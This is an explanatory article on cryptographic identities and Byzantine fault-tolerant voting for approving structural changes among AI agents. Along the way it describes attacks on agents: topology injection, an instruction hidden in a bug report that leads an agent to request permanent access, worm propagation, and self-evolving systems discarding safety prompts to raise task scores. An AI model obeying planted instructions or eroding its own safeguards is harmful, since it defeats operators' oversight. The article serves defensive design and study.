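# Cryptographic identities and Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus for approving structural changes among AI agents

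## Structural changes in agent ecosystems and the idea of a binding vote

Byzantine fault-tolerant approval is a proposed way to control structural changes in large groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a code runner or a database connection, and reads the result. An agent ecosystem is a set of such agents, often run by different parties, that exchange messages, share resources and can change one another's permissions or membership. Under the proposal, every agent has a cryptographic identity, which lets others check who signed a message. A structural change takes effect only once enough validators, meaning identified agents or programs with a right to vote, have signed their approval. The voting rules are meant to work even when some validators lie, stay silent or collude.

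Whether anyone needs a binding vote depends largely on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for an Australian government department, distinguishes deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open settings with no central authority. A single organisation can change its own agents without a vote. When several organisations share an environment, none can decide on a structural change alone, and a vote gives them a decision that each can check. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the far end of this range, with billions of agents from different owners, including software agents that start, move or shut down on demand.

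### What counts as a structural change

A structural change alters who belongs to the ecosystem, who may contact or command whom, what an agent may do, which model or code it runs, or how the group makes decisions. For example, giving another agent the password to a mailbox is a structural change, while sending an email is an ordinary action.

A change in membership is the clearest example of a structural change. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, studied swarms of robots that estimate how much of a floor is white and vote out members they suspect of sending false readings. Each voting robot submits a list of suspects. After a short wait, a program shared by the whole swarm removes any robot named on at least half of the lists. Newcomers can vote only after they have contributed a set number of valid estimates.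 The swarm expelled fewer honest robots when that number was ten than when it was one.

A copied agent can do nothing that the original could not, but it shares the original's flaws, and Reid and colleagues warn that many instances of one design can fail in the same way at once. Copying can also make agents hard to tell apart. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that splits an overloaded agent into two specialists, neither of which may hold a tool that the parent lacked. A coordinator then takes over the parent's identifier and network address, so outside callers see no difference, even though the name now refers to a different arrangement of software. In tests with simulated tools, splitting raised success on coding tasks from 3.3% to 61.7%, so operators will probably want to use it.

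Rewiring a team changes which agents talk to each other. In *MANTA* (2026), a planner model receives an audit of a team's failures and proposes one small change to the team's structure, which ordinary code then validates and applies. Such changes affect security even when every agent stays the same. *MESA* (2026) reports that attacks on a customer-service team succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and 10% when they formed a mesh, a layout with many redundant links. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) points out that agents in a chain may summarise or filter information before passing it on, and this loss of information may partly explain the difference.

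The running example below follows a change to permissions. An agent might, for instance, draft a new access rule for a company's cloud servers. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) treats such a draft as a proposal for validators to judge, whereas a conventional system would treat it as a command from an authorised user.

An agent's model or prompt can also change, and sometimes the agent makes the change itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) discusses Promptbreeder, a system that rewrites both its task prompts and the prompts it uses to rewrite them. A safety instruction in one of those prompts has no special protection, so if deleting it raises the task score, the system tends to keep the version without it.

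Finally, the group can change how it decides. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes agents that vote on adding, modifying or repealing their own rules. An experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) shows most clearly how much the voting rule can matter. Five language-model agents share a simulated fishery and write laws as short Python programs, which run every round once enacted. Under majority vote, 3.4% of the laws that would expel a member passed. In a variant where one agent could enact laws alone, all such laws passed.

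### Why structural changes are riskier than ordinary actions

Sidik and colleagues' system treats repairing a failed tool call differently from reorganising the team, which is a structural change. If a repair goes wrong, the only task that fails is one that would have failed anyway, whereas a bad reorganisation damages every later task until someone reverses it. The system therefore makes repairs on the spot, but runs a proposed new team silently alongside the old one for five tasks before the new team may take over.

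Persistence helps attackers as well. A malicious instruction planted in an ordinary agent normally disappears when the session ends, but in an agent that updates itself, it can end up in long-term memory, a newly written tool or the model's weights. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attack payloads on the self-updating path of Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and all 40 persisted even though Hermes includes a security scanner. Other frameworks may do better.

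A less obvious danger is that a structural change can affect what later checks catch. If an agent gains write access to a server that stores the record of its actions, an auditor reading that record is then relying on the agent not to tamper with it. Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Lin and colleagues describe a safety component that weakens slightly with each revision. Comparing the newest version with the previous one reveals nothing alarming, but comparing across ten versions may show that the safeguard has gone. A safety test covers only the version tested, and an agent that keeps modifying itself soon differs from that version.

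Agents that design their own connections add a new route of attack. In some recent systems, a "meta-agent" writes new code for each task to determine which agents exist and how they connect. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that an attacker can manipulate the meta-agent into producing a forbidden layout, such as one that links a public chatbot to a confidential database, without breaking into any working agent. They call this "topology injection". Reviewers cannot inspect the layout in advance because it does not exist until the task arrives. Even without an attacker, a system that searches for cheap and fast layouts may drop the agents that verify the others' work.

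Wibowo and Polyzos argue this from how the systems work, without an experiment, and describe such attacks as largely unexplored. There is better evidence that existing connections carry attacks. In 1,800 trials cited by Lin and colleagues, a self-propagating program called ClawWorm infected other agents 64.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues expect such infections to spread fastest in densely connected networks, whereas *MESA* found that the dense mesh was the safer layout. Both are probably right, because extra links give agents more chances to correct one corrupted message but also give a worm more routes to spread. A validator voting on new connections would need to know which threat matters more in that case.

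A common precaution in these designs is to separate proposing a change from applying it. In *MANTA*, the model proposes changes and fixed code applies them. Wibowo and Polyzos likewise recommend treating a coordinating agent's routing decisions as proposals that must pass other safeguards. A binding vote puts a group of validators between the two steps. The vote is binding because the component that applies changes requires proof of enough approvals, so an agent that loses the vote cannot make the change anyway.

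### Keys, signatures and hashes

That proof uses three standard cryptographic tools. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check what the owner produces with the private key, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from it.

A digital signature is a short piece of data that the owner of a private key computes from the key and a message. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that all three belong together. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if the checker uses another party's key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show that the message is true or that no thief has copied the key.

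A hash function is a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed size, commonly 256 bits, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so validators can commit to every word of a long proposal by signing only its hash.

### Byzantine faults, quorums and certificates

A Byzantine fault is worse than a crash because the faulty computer keeps running and may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different peers. The name comes from a story that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a fortress and can communicate only by messenger. They must either all attack or all retreat, because a partial attack would end in a rout. Suppose that four of nine generals favour attack, four favour retreat, and the ninth is a traitor who tells each group that he will follow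 its plan. Each group then counts five votes for its own plan, so four generals attack without the others and are defeated.

Signatures help because a traitor who signs two conflicting statements about the same decision, which is known as equivocation, produces evidence against himself. The evidence is useful only if the loyal generals compare messages before they act, so Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols make the voters exchange messages in rounds before anyone treats a decision as final.

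A binding vote has *n* validators. The designers assume that at most *f* of them are Byzantine, and a change needs signed approvals from *q* validators. Any set of at least *q* validators is a quorum. A certificate is a bundle of *q* signed approvals from distinct validators for exactly the same proposed change. Anyone who knows the validators' public keys can check a certificate, even months later, without trusting whoever collected the signatures.

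### Seven validators and one request

In an example ecosystem with seven validators, a structural change needs five approvals (*n* = 7, *q* = 5). The designers assume that at most two validators are Byzantine, since the classical protocols require fewer than a third of the voters to be faulty. A deployment agent in the ecosystem releases new versions of a company's software. Until now it could write only to a test copy, and it asks for write access to the live production system that customers use.

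The agent writes a proposal with its public key, the system concerned, the exact permission requested, an expiry date thirty days away and the reasons for the request. The proposal also includes the current value of a counter that goes up whenever the ecosystem's structure changes. The agent signs the whole proposal and sends it to the seven validators.

Each validator then checks the request. Mechanical checks confirm that the signature is valid, the counter is current and the request is in the right form, but other checks require judgment. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent trying to fix a database that keeps timing out proposes a firewall change that would open the database to the entire internet. The change passes a mechanical check because its syntax is correct and the agent has the authority to edit firewall rules. A validator has to recognize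 that opening the database to the internet is an absurd way to fix a connection problem.

Suppose five validators approve the deployment agent's request. A sixth rejects it because the access would extend to customer records, and the seventh is offline. Each vote is a signed statement containing the validator's identity, its decision, the hash of the proposal and the counter value. The five approvals form a certificate. The objection is recorded but does not block the change, because the rule requires only that at least five validators approve.

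Finally, the request goes to an execution gate, the only component that can grant the permission. The gate checks that the certificate contains valid signatures from five different registered validators and that all five cover the hash of the submitted proposal. If someone has meanwhile changed "thirty days" to "permanently", the hash no longer matches and the gate rejects the request. The gate also compares the counter values, so nobody can reuse an old certificate after the ecosystem has changed. The deployment agent receives write access only if all these checks pass.

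The prototype by He and Yu works in much the same way, but it weights votes by expertise and confidence instead of requiring five votes. Its validators run in sealed containers with no direct network access and cannot make changes themselves. The design protects the process from vote to execution, but it cannot ensure that the validators decide well. Validators that follow every rule may still approve the same bad change, which is the problem named in the title of *The Honest Quorum Problem*.

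### How mature the idea is

The voting theory is old and well tested. Its central results date from around 1980. In 1999, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published a protocol fast enough for practical use, and engineers have since built Byzantine fault tolerance into airliner control systems and blockchains. People also hold binding electronic votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), where a program on a blockchain carries out the result. Some DAOs control financial services in this way. Zakir and colleagues adopted this model for their robots.

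Researchers began applying this theory to language-model agents much more recently. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites Castro and Liskov's protocol alongside a group of proposals for agent identity, nearly all from 2025. Most of the work that followed consists of papers and prototypes. He and Yu tested theirs on 500 constructed scenarios, and Zakir and colleagues worked mainly in simulation, with some demonstrations on real robots. *AgentCity* (2026) sets out a constitution for agent economies, with emergency powers that require at least two adjudicators to sign, but Rehm notes that it reports no completed evaluation.

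Companies have had little occasion to try any of this. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that many ran several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands subtasks to temporary worker agents under a single owner's control.

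## What an agent's identity proves, and who is given a vote

The execution gate in the seven-validator example counts signatures from registered keys, so how well it protects the production system depends on how well the operator maintains the registry. The operator must decide which keys belong in it, and anyone who relies on a vote needs to know what a valid signature proves.

### Issuing, using, rotating and revoking a key

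An agent's identity begins when its host computer generates a key pair. The private key should stay on that machine, ideally inside a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. The operator sends the registry the public key and a signature made with the private key, which proves that the operator controls that key.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a registry, BAID, built on a test version of Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs. A user first passes an identity check and receives a user record, then creates a linked record for each agent. Registering a user took about 390,000 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and registering an agent took about 508,000. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit, registering an agent would cost about 0.0005 ether.

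The agent can now sign proposals or votes, and the contents of each signed message matter. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes an agent that signs every step it takes on another blockchain, Solana. Each message starts with a fixed label, which prevents anyone from reusing a signature for a different purpose. The message includes a step counter but does not identify the program it is meant for, so, as Suzuki points out, someone could replay the agent's first step in a second program. That would do little harm in Suzuki's system, but it could matter more in a vote, because an approval given in a test ecosystem might also count in the real one unless the signed message identifies the ecosystem.

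Operators periodically replace, or rotate, keys to limit how long a stolen copy stays useful. The agent therefore needs a name that stays the same when its key changes. One option is a decentralized identifier (DID), a standard kind of address that leads to a document listing the owner's public keys. With most kinds of DID, the owner can replace a key in the document and keep the address. Normally the old key signs the new one, so a thief who has the old key can sign a replacement too. BAID avoids this by giving the user a separate key and allowing only the user's account to update an agent's record.

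Revocation is a notice to everyone to stop accepting a key. In BAID, the user marks the agent as deregistered, which uses about 124,000 gas, and the old record stays available for audits. A revoked key still produces mathematically valid signatures, so the gate must look up each key's current status when it receives a certificate. The gate cannot rely on a date inside the signed message, since a thief can write any date.

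Short-lived credentials reduce the need for revocation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) builds on existing internet standards to propose best practices for agents. According to API Evangelist's summary of the draft, each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials, which an issuer grants after checking evidence about the software. A stolen credential stops working when it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. But if the issuer goes offline for long, agents can no longer prove who they are.

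In the example, if a thief copies one validator's key, that validator counts as one of the two faults the design tolerates until someone revokes the key. The signature method must also be strong enough to prevent forgery. Suzuki notes that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the method the Solana agent uses, letting an attacker sign as the agent without stealing its key.

### What else people want a signature to prove

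A valid signature on an approval ties the vote to a validator's key. People usually also want to know who is responsible for the vote, which model and prompt the operator registered, and whether the registered software produced the vote. Each of these questions needs its own evidence.

The usual evidence of who answers for an agent is a verifiable credential, a statement that an issuer signs about someone else. For example, a company registry might sign a statement that a public key belongs to a certain firm. The firm's agent presents the credential, and the recipient checks the issuer's signature and a public list of revoked credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) adds a delegation layer, in which a human principal grants an agent authority for a limited time. If the issuer checked properly, this shows whom to hold responsible, but not that anyone at the firm read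 a particular vote.

BAID also requires a scan of the operator's face. The agent's host compares a fresh camera image with a stored template and proves that they match without revealing either. This makes sense for an agent that spends its owner's money, but it seems a poor fit for a validator that should be able to vote while its operator is asleep.

**Which code or configuration the operator registered.** Here the mechanism is a hash. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, from largely the same team as BAID, defines an agent's identity as

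BAID = H(program commitment ‖ H(configuration) ‖ user ID ‖ salt)

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and the salt is a random number. The program commitment is a fingerprint of the code. The configuration can include hashes of the model's weights and prompt template, as well as the agent's tool permissions and safety policy. Changing even one comma in the prompt template therefore produces a different identity.

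Because operators update their agents, the design links the versions in a chain. The commitment for each new version is a single hash of the previous commitment, a digest of the update, and the operator's signature. An auditor can then follow the agent's history, and nobody can remove a version from the middle without detection.

The registered hash does not prove which software is running now. Also, many operators rent a language model over the internet and never see its weights, so they can register only the name and version the provider gives them.

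The hardest claim to establish is that an agent is still running the software it registered. Ramil and colleagues describe an actor who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. After the swap, the key still works and the registered hash has not changed.

One remedy is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. The chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A validator's peers can compare that hash with the registered one. Such a system can certify that a given program produced a given output from a given input (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). The peers must trust the chip and its maker. They must also check what the hash covers, because some standards identify only the server or container, as Ramil and colleagues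 point out about SPIFFE, a widely used standard for cloud software.

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs or relying on trusted hardware. BAID runs the agent's program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces such a proof for each turn of a conversation. Each proof also shows that the previous one is valid, so an operator cannot reorder or replace earlier turns. The measurements below show that proofs are slow to make but quick to check.

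| What the proof covers | Source | Time to make | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face matches the template | Lin, Zhang and colleagues | 15 s | 14 ms |
| Configuration matches the registered hash | Lin, Zhang and colleagues | 31 s | 28 ms |
| One turn of the agent's program | Lin, Zhang and colleagues | 38–40 s | 43–93 ms |
| A chain of up to 32 steps | *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* | 39–48 s | 67–75 ms |
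| A final step with 16 KB of data | *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* | 180–190 s | 67–69 ms |
| One step of a network with 416 weights | Suzuki | 39 s | 247,000 Solana compute units |

A forty-second delay would be too long for every message in a conversation, but it hardly matters for a vote on thirty days of write access. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* recommends checking the configuration at startup, producing audit evidence in batches during normal work, and requiring a stronger proof only in a dispute.

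In BAID, the language model can run on a remote server, outside the proof. An additional technique shows that a reply came from a particular provider's server, such as OpenAI's. Together, the proofs establish that the registered program correctly handled a reply from that provider, but not which model the provider ran.

Ramil and colleagues propose also checking behaviour, by comparing an agent's performance over time with its registered description. This could catch a swapped model without relying on whoever certified the original. I expect it to miss a replacement that behaves normally until a particular proposal arrives.

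A program is different from a running copy of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that internet engineers have often been imprecise about this distinction. If an operator starts fifty copies of one registered program, all fifty have the same configuration hash, so each needs its own key for others to tell them apart.

### Deriving a model's weights from its key

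In most of these schemes, the operator creates a model and a key separately and then links them in a registry. Suzuki instead computes the model from the key. HKDF, a standard function that stretches a short secret into a long string of random-looking bytes, turns the private key into all 416 weights of a small neural network:

W = HKDF(private key, fixed label)

At registration, the agent's host computer proves that the public key and a hash of the weights come from the same private key. A program on the blockchain checks the proof and stores the hash. At each later step, the host proves that it ran the network correctly from its last recorded state, and the proof reveals the hash of the weights it used. The program rejects the step unless this hash matches the stored one and the result is signed with the agent's key.

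A signature alone stops an outsider who lacks the key. The check on the weights stops the operator, who has the key, from swapping in another model under the same identity. When Suzuki tried such a swap, the blockchain program rejected it. In a longer run, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, with two restarts, and the program rejected none of them.

This is a strong link, but it rules out training, because changing the weights would mean they no longer match the key. The operator can only generate many keys and keep one whose random network happens to behave conveniently. Suzuki also expects the computation needed for a proof to grow roughly in proportion to the computation being proved, and a language model has billions of weights. A validator that has to judge firewall rules cannot use this method today.

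The design also makes key theft worse. A thief gains the agent's weights, its history and its full authority, and the system offers no way to move that authority to a safe key. Deriving a new key from the old one does not help, because the thief can derive it too. Suzuki suggests registering a separate recovery key at the start. Until someone builds that, the owner of a stolen identity has to abandon it and start again.

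### Misled agents and shared keys

Suppose a deployment agent has a valid key, a known operator and a registered configuration, and trusted hardware confirms what is running. The agent then reads a bug report in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to request permanent access to customer records, and it writes and signs the request. Every identity check passes because the real agent made the request.

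Suzuki's system has the same weakness. The proofs stop an attacker from overwriting the network's stored state, but harmful inputs can still shape that state through valid steps. Suzuki cites a case from Spore.fun, a project with autonomous agents on a blockchain, where people repeatedly fed an agent a phrase until it began using the phrase too. Authenticating the input would not solve this. Allen and colleagues note that a system can prove which website data came from, but not that the website was right.

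A signature check cannot distinguish two copies of an agent that hold the same private key. The copies get no extra votes if the gate counts each key once. When Suzuki submitted two competing steps for the same agent, the blockchain accepted one and rejected the other. But two copies of a validator may read different messages and sign opposite votes, so their operator appears guilty of equivocation even though neither copy broke a rule on purpose.

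A copy with a new key is more worrying for a vote, because it looks like another voter.

### Standards for agent identity

Several organisations are working on common rules. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, treats an agent much like any other cloud program. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

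NIST, the US federal standards institute, asked in a February concept paper how to identify, authorise and audit agents (NIST, 2026). Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to the centre's project page.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, registers each agent as a unique token. As Suzuki describes it, the token points to an "agent card" stored elsewhere, which contains the agent's claimed identity and capabilities. Separate registries hold reputation and validation records. The card alone does not prove its claims, but the standard allows zero-knowledge proofs as one way to support them.

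Identifying agents can reduce the privacy of the people behind them. Flanagan worries that services could link the activities of someone's agents and learn about a medical condition or a secret job search. She points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Voting makes this privacy harder to preserve, because a group that wants to limit each operator's votes must be able to tell which agents have the same operator.

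### Why each key cannot simply have a vote

In a Sybil attack, one party obtains many identities to gain many votes. The classic analysis, John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considers computers that know one another only through messages and have no central authority to vouch for them. The other assumptions favor the defenders, since every message arrives within a known time. Each identity is a hash of a public key, so nobody can forge it, but anyone can create more identities.

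Douceur argues that two strangers can prove they are two parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a computer could send each identity a different hard puzzle and accept only those that answer within a minute. He then proved four results that show how badly such tests work.

First, resources are unequal, so a party with five times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass the test five times. If the example ecosystem gave a vote to anyone who solved a puzzle, this party could produce a certificate of five approvals by itself.

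The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker could use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not remove the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. If members do not coordinate when they accept identities, even a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of members at a different time. With 100 honest members and five needed to vouch, this attacker can obtain 20 identities by Douceur's formula.

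Avoiding these problems would require participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more vouchers than there are faulty participants. Douceur concluded that large systems cannot realistically meet these conditions, and I think they are even harder to meet with AI agents. Anyone can rent more computing power for the length of a test, and Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identities at negligible cost.

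Some evidence suggests that people create agents in large numbers. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each.

### Registries and accountable operators

Douceur's remedy is an authority that certifies identities. In a permissioned registry, somebody decides which validators may join, and keys outside the registry have no vote. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. It adds that the authority must ensure that each party receives exactly one identity, and that Douceur does not explain how to do this.

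Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that assign them. A planned change to the addressing system would have weakened the network's security without any change to its code. An agent ecosystem that gives a vote to every account with a verified phone number would depend on phone companies in the same way.

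A registry works well for organisations that already know one another. Its main weakness is that it counts validators rather than the organisations that run them. The design tolerates two Byzantine validators out of seven, so a dishonest company that runs three would exceed the limit by itself.

The better rule is therefore one vote per accountable operator, however many agents the operator runs. BAID's records would support this, since each user record lists the user's agents. BAID does not limit how many agents a user may register, so the voting rule has to count users. The public list of agents also creates the kind of link that worries Flanagan.

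Operators can still cheat by setting up shell companies or borrowing other people's identities, but a convincing company takes more time and money to create than a key and leaves legal records. I think this is the best starting point for the seven-validator example, where a few known organisations share a production system.

### Reputation as a source of votes

If an open group has no registrar that everyone accepts, it can make participants earn their votes, as in the robot swarm, where newcomers first had to contribute valid estimates. Anyone who creates a new identity must then do the work of building its record before it gets a vote.

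An agent can earn trust with little effort and then abuse it where more is at stake. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* tests this in a simulation with five kinds of task. Malicious agents behave well when generating code, praise one another, and then move to security reviews, where they deliver bad work. The simulation compares random selection of agents with several reputation systems, including EigenTrust, an established method that combines participants' ratings of one another into a single score for each.

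When agents were chosen by a single global EigenTrust score, attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when agents were chosen at random. The global score did worse because attackers who had earned a good reputation in one field were also trusted in another where they hadn't earned it. Keeping separate scores for each field gave a rate of 21.6%. The proposed method, which shares limited evidence between fields and confiscates deposits after proven fraud, reduced the rate to 2.9%.

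The method that produced that last figure also wrongly flagged about 55% of honest agents. According to the paper, real use would need better thresholds, appeals and human oversight. Losing a vote through a false accusation is serious, especially if attackers can provoke the accusations. Reputation can also mislead with AI agents, because a good record may describe a model that the operator has since replaced.

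### Does losing a deposit deter an AI agent?

In a stake system, voters lock up money and get votes according to the amount. Splitting the money among a hundred identities brings no extra votes, so the system resists Sybil attacks without having to check who the voters are. The drawback is that rich participants get more votes.

Stake is also supposed to discourage bad behaviour, because the system can confiscate it ("slashing"). *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* requires that an offender forfeit at least as much of its deposit as any single attack could gain. If an attack could earn $1 million and offenders lose half their deposit, each deposit must be at least $2 million.

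This assumes that the system catches every offender. If it can prove only one offence in four, the expected loss falls to a quarter and the necessary deposit rises to $8 million. The simulation shows the same effect. When bad work led to proof of fraud 25% of the time, attackers still made a profit of about 9% on their outlay. At 50%, they lost about half their outlay.

In the simulation discussed above, slashing reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 33.3% to 2.9%. The simulated attackers follow a script and do not change their plans when they lose money, so the improvement comes from finding and excluding them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model would choose to behave better because a deposit was at risk.

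The threat of losing a deposit may not deter misconduct by validators. The deposit normally belongs to the operator, so the threat mainly gives the operator a reason to choose validators carefully and watch them. An agent that follows a planted instruction does not weigh the loss of the deposit. Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the value of write access to a production system, since an attacker might sell the data elsewhere.

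The other difficulty is proving that a validator misbehaved. Two conflicting signed votes are clear evidence of equivocation, so a program can confiscate the deposit automatically, but an honest-looking vote for a harmful change contains no such evidence. Suzuki makes the same point about a committee that reports on the outside world. If its members consistently sign the same falsehood, the blockchain holds no true record to contradict them, and so no basis for punishing them. A group could punish validators for every approval that later turns out badly, but they would then have a strong reason to reject everything.

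I would use deposits in the example only as a supplement, to punish double voting, because they give little reason to expect good judgment from an AI validator.

### Separate voters with the same evidence

Even seven validators with seven unrelated operators may contribute less than seven independent opinions. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports that a group already has. In the notation of information theory,

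I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where Θ is the unknown fact, R the existing reports and Z the new one. The new report may come from a different agent, use different words and have a perfectly genuine signature. Nobody needs to have acted dishonestly.

Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent, which read artificial documents and reported on them. A simple program combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true answer. With one report on one document, the range contained the true answer 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the figure fell to 26.3% because the range had become far too narrow. The problem disappeared when the reports drew on enough separate documents.

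Repeated readings of one document also tended to contain the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.72. If every pair of readings is correlated at that level, averaging five readings reduces the reading error only about as much as 1.3 independent readings would.

Discarding reports that look alike does not solve this. In Bara's experiment, a filter that did so responded strongly to differences in wording but barely to whether the reports came from separate evidence. Bara also proves that no method can reliably tell from the reports alone whether their evidence is separate, so the group needs a record of where each report's evidence came from.

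For the deployment agent's request, this suggests that each signed vote should list the evidence the validator examined. Five validly signed approvals have only one source of evidence if they all rely on the agent's own explanation of why it needs access.

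## How Byzantine agreement decides on one change, and how many faulty voters it tolerates

Collecting five signatures from the seven validators can fail to settle on a change when two proposals compete for the same place in the ecosystem's history. Suppose the structure counter stands at 41, so the next change will be number 42. The deployment agent's request for thirty days of write access reaches four validators first, and another agent's request reaches the other three first. Each validator signs the request it received first, so neither request gets five approvals.

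If no validator may ever sign a second proposal for number 42, the ecosystem is stuck. If validators may switch, they could produce a second, conflicting certificate. Faulty validators may have signed both proposals, so somebody might already hold five signatures for the first one. A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol lets validators switch only when they have evidence that the first proposal cannot already have passed.

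The standard protocol for this kind of agreement is *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (PBFT), which Castro and Liskov (1999) designed for replicated servers, such as several copies of a file system that must carry out the same commands in the same order. Validators can follow the same steps to agree on structural changes, with one adjustment described below.

### Three rounds of messages

One validator acts as leader and the others check its work. If the validators are numbered 0 to 6, validator 0 leads first. If validator 0 fails, validator 1 takes over, and so on up to validator 6, after which the role returns to validator 0. The period under one leader is called a "view".

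| Message | Sender | Signed contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Deployment agent | The change it wants, a timestamp, its identity |
| Pre-prepare | Leader | View, change number, hash of the request |
| Prepare | Each other validator that agrees | The same view, number and hash, plus its identity |
| Commit | Each validator that has seen five agree | The same view, number and hash, plus its identity |
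| View-change | A validator that suspects the leader | Number of the next view, with proof of any request that five validators had accepted |
| New-view | Next leader | The view-change messages it relies on, and the proposals that follow from them |

The leader first sends a pre-prepare message that assigns number 42 to the deployment agent's request. Another validator accepts this message only if the signatures are valid, the hash matches the request and the view is current. It must not have accepted a different request with the same view and number. The number must also fall within a set range, because a faulty leader could otherwise use up the available numbers by jumping to a very large one.

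A validator that accepts the leader's message and approves the change sends a prepare message to all the others. In the example, validators 0 to 4 approve, validator 5 objects and validator 6 is offline. The leader's message and four matching prepare messages make five approvals. A validator that holds all five is "prepared".

The third round is needed because messages can get lost. Validator 2 might hold all five approvals while the others have seen only three or four. If the leader crashed at that moment, the others might start again with a different request. Each prepared validator therefore sends the others a commit message to confirm that it holds five matching approvals. Once a validator is prepared and has five commits, it treats the change as final. According to *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022), pre-prepare assigns a place in the order, prepare makes that assignment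 unique, and commit lets the next leader continue safely.

If the execution gate acted on five approvals alone, it could grant access under a decision that the validators later replace. The certificate it receives should therefore include five signed commits as well as the five approvals.

### What a lying leader can try

The leader cannot alter the request, because the deployment agent signed it. But the agent may be colluding with the leader and have signed two versions, one for thirty days and one for permanent access. Suppose validators 0 and 1 are Byzantine and validator 0 leads. Validator 0 sends the thirty-day version to three correct validators and the permanent version to the other two, and validator 1 approves both. The thirty-day version gets five approvals and the permanent version gets four.

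No other split works better for the attackers. Each version needs approvals from three correct validators in addition to the two Byzantine ones, but there are only five correct validators, and each approves at most one version in a view.

A leader can also stay silent, skip numbers or send a request to only some of the group. These actions delay a decision but cannot produce two conflicting ones. More subtly, a leader can follow every rule but put its allies' requests first. The checks above do not catch this, because choosing the order is the leader's job.

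Each validator starts a timer when it receives a valid request, so that the group can replace a stalled leader. If the timer runs out before a decision, the validator stops taking part in the current view and sends everyone a view-change message. Once the next leader has five of these messages, counting its own, it sends them all to the group with a new proposal for each unfinished number.

The five messages determine those proposals. If any message contains proof that a request had five approvals for number 42, the new leader must propose that request again for the same number. If the messages contain several such proofs, the leader must use the one from the latest view. If they contain none, it must propose an empty request for that number. The other validators repeat the calculation and reject a leader that gets it wrong.

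Suppose the thirty-day request received its five commits just before validator 0 failed. At most two of those commits came from Byzantine validators, so at least three correct validators hold the proof. Any five view-change messages leave out only two validators, so at least one message comes from one of those three. The new leader will therefore learn of the decision and cannot hide it from the others.

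Castro and Liskov also had to stop faulty validators from triggering endless leader replacements. A view change needs requests from at least three validators, so two Byzantine ones cannot force it on their own. Each failed attempt doubles the waiting time, which gives messages on a slow network more time to arrive. Because the leadership rotates, at most two faulty leaders can serve in a row.

Castro and Liskov's protocol needs adjusting for AI validators because it assumes that replicas are deterministic, meaning that every correct replica gives the same result for the same request in the same state. Two correct AI validators may disagree about a request, and either may change its verdict on a second reading. If three validators rejected a proposal, it would never finish, their timers would run out and the group would replace a correct leader. A change that had already passed might also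 fail to be approved again under the next leader.

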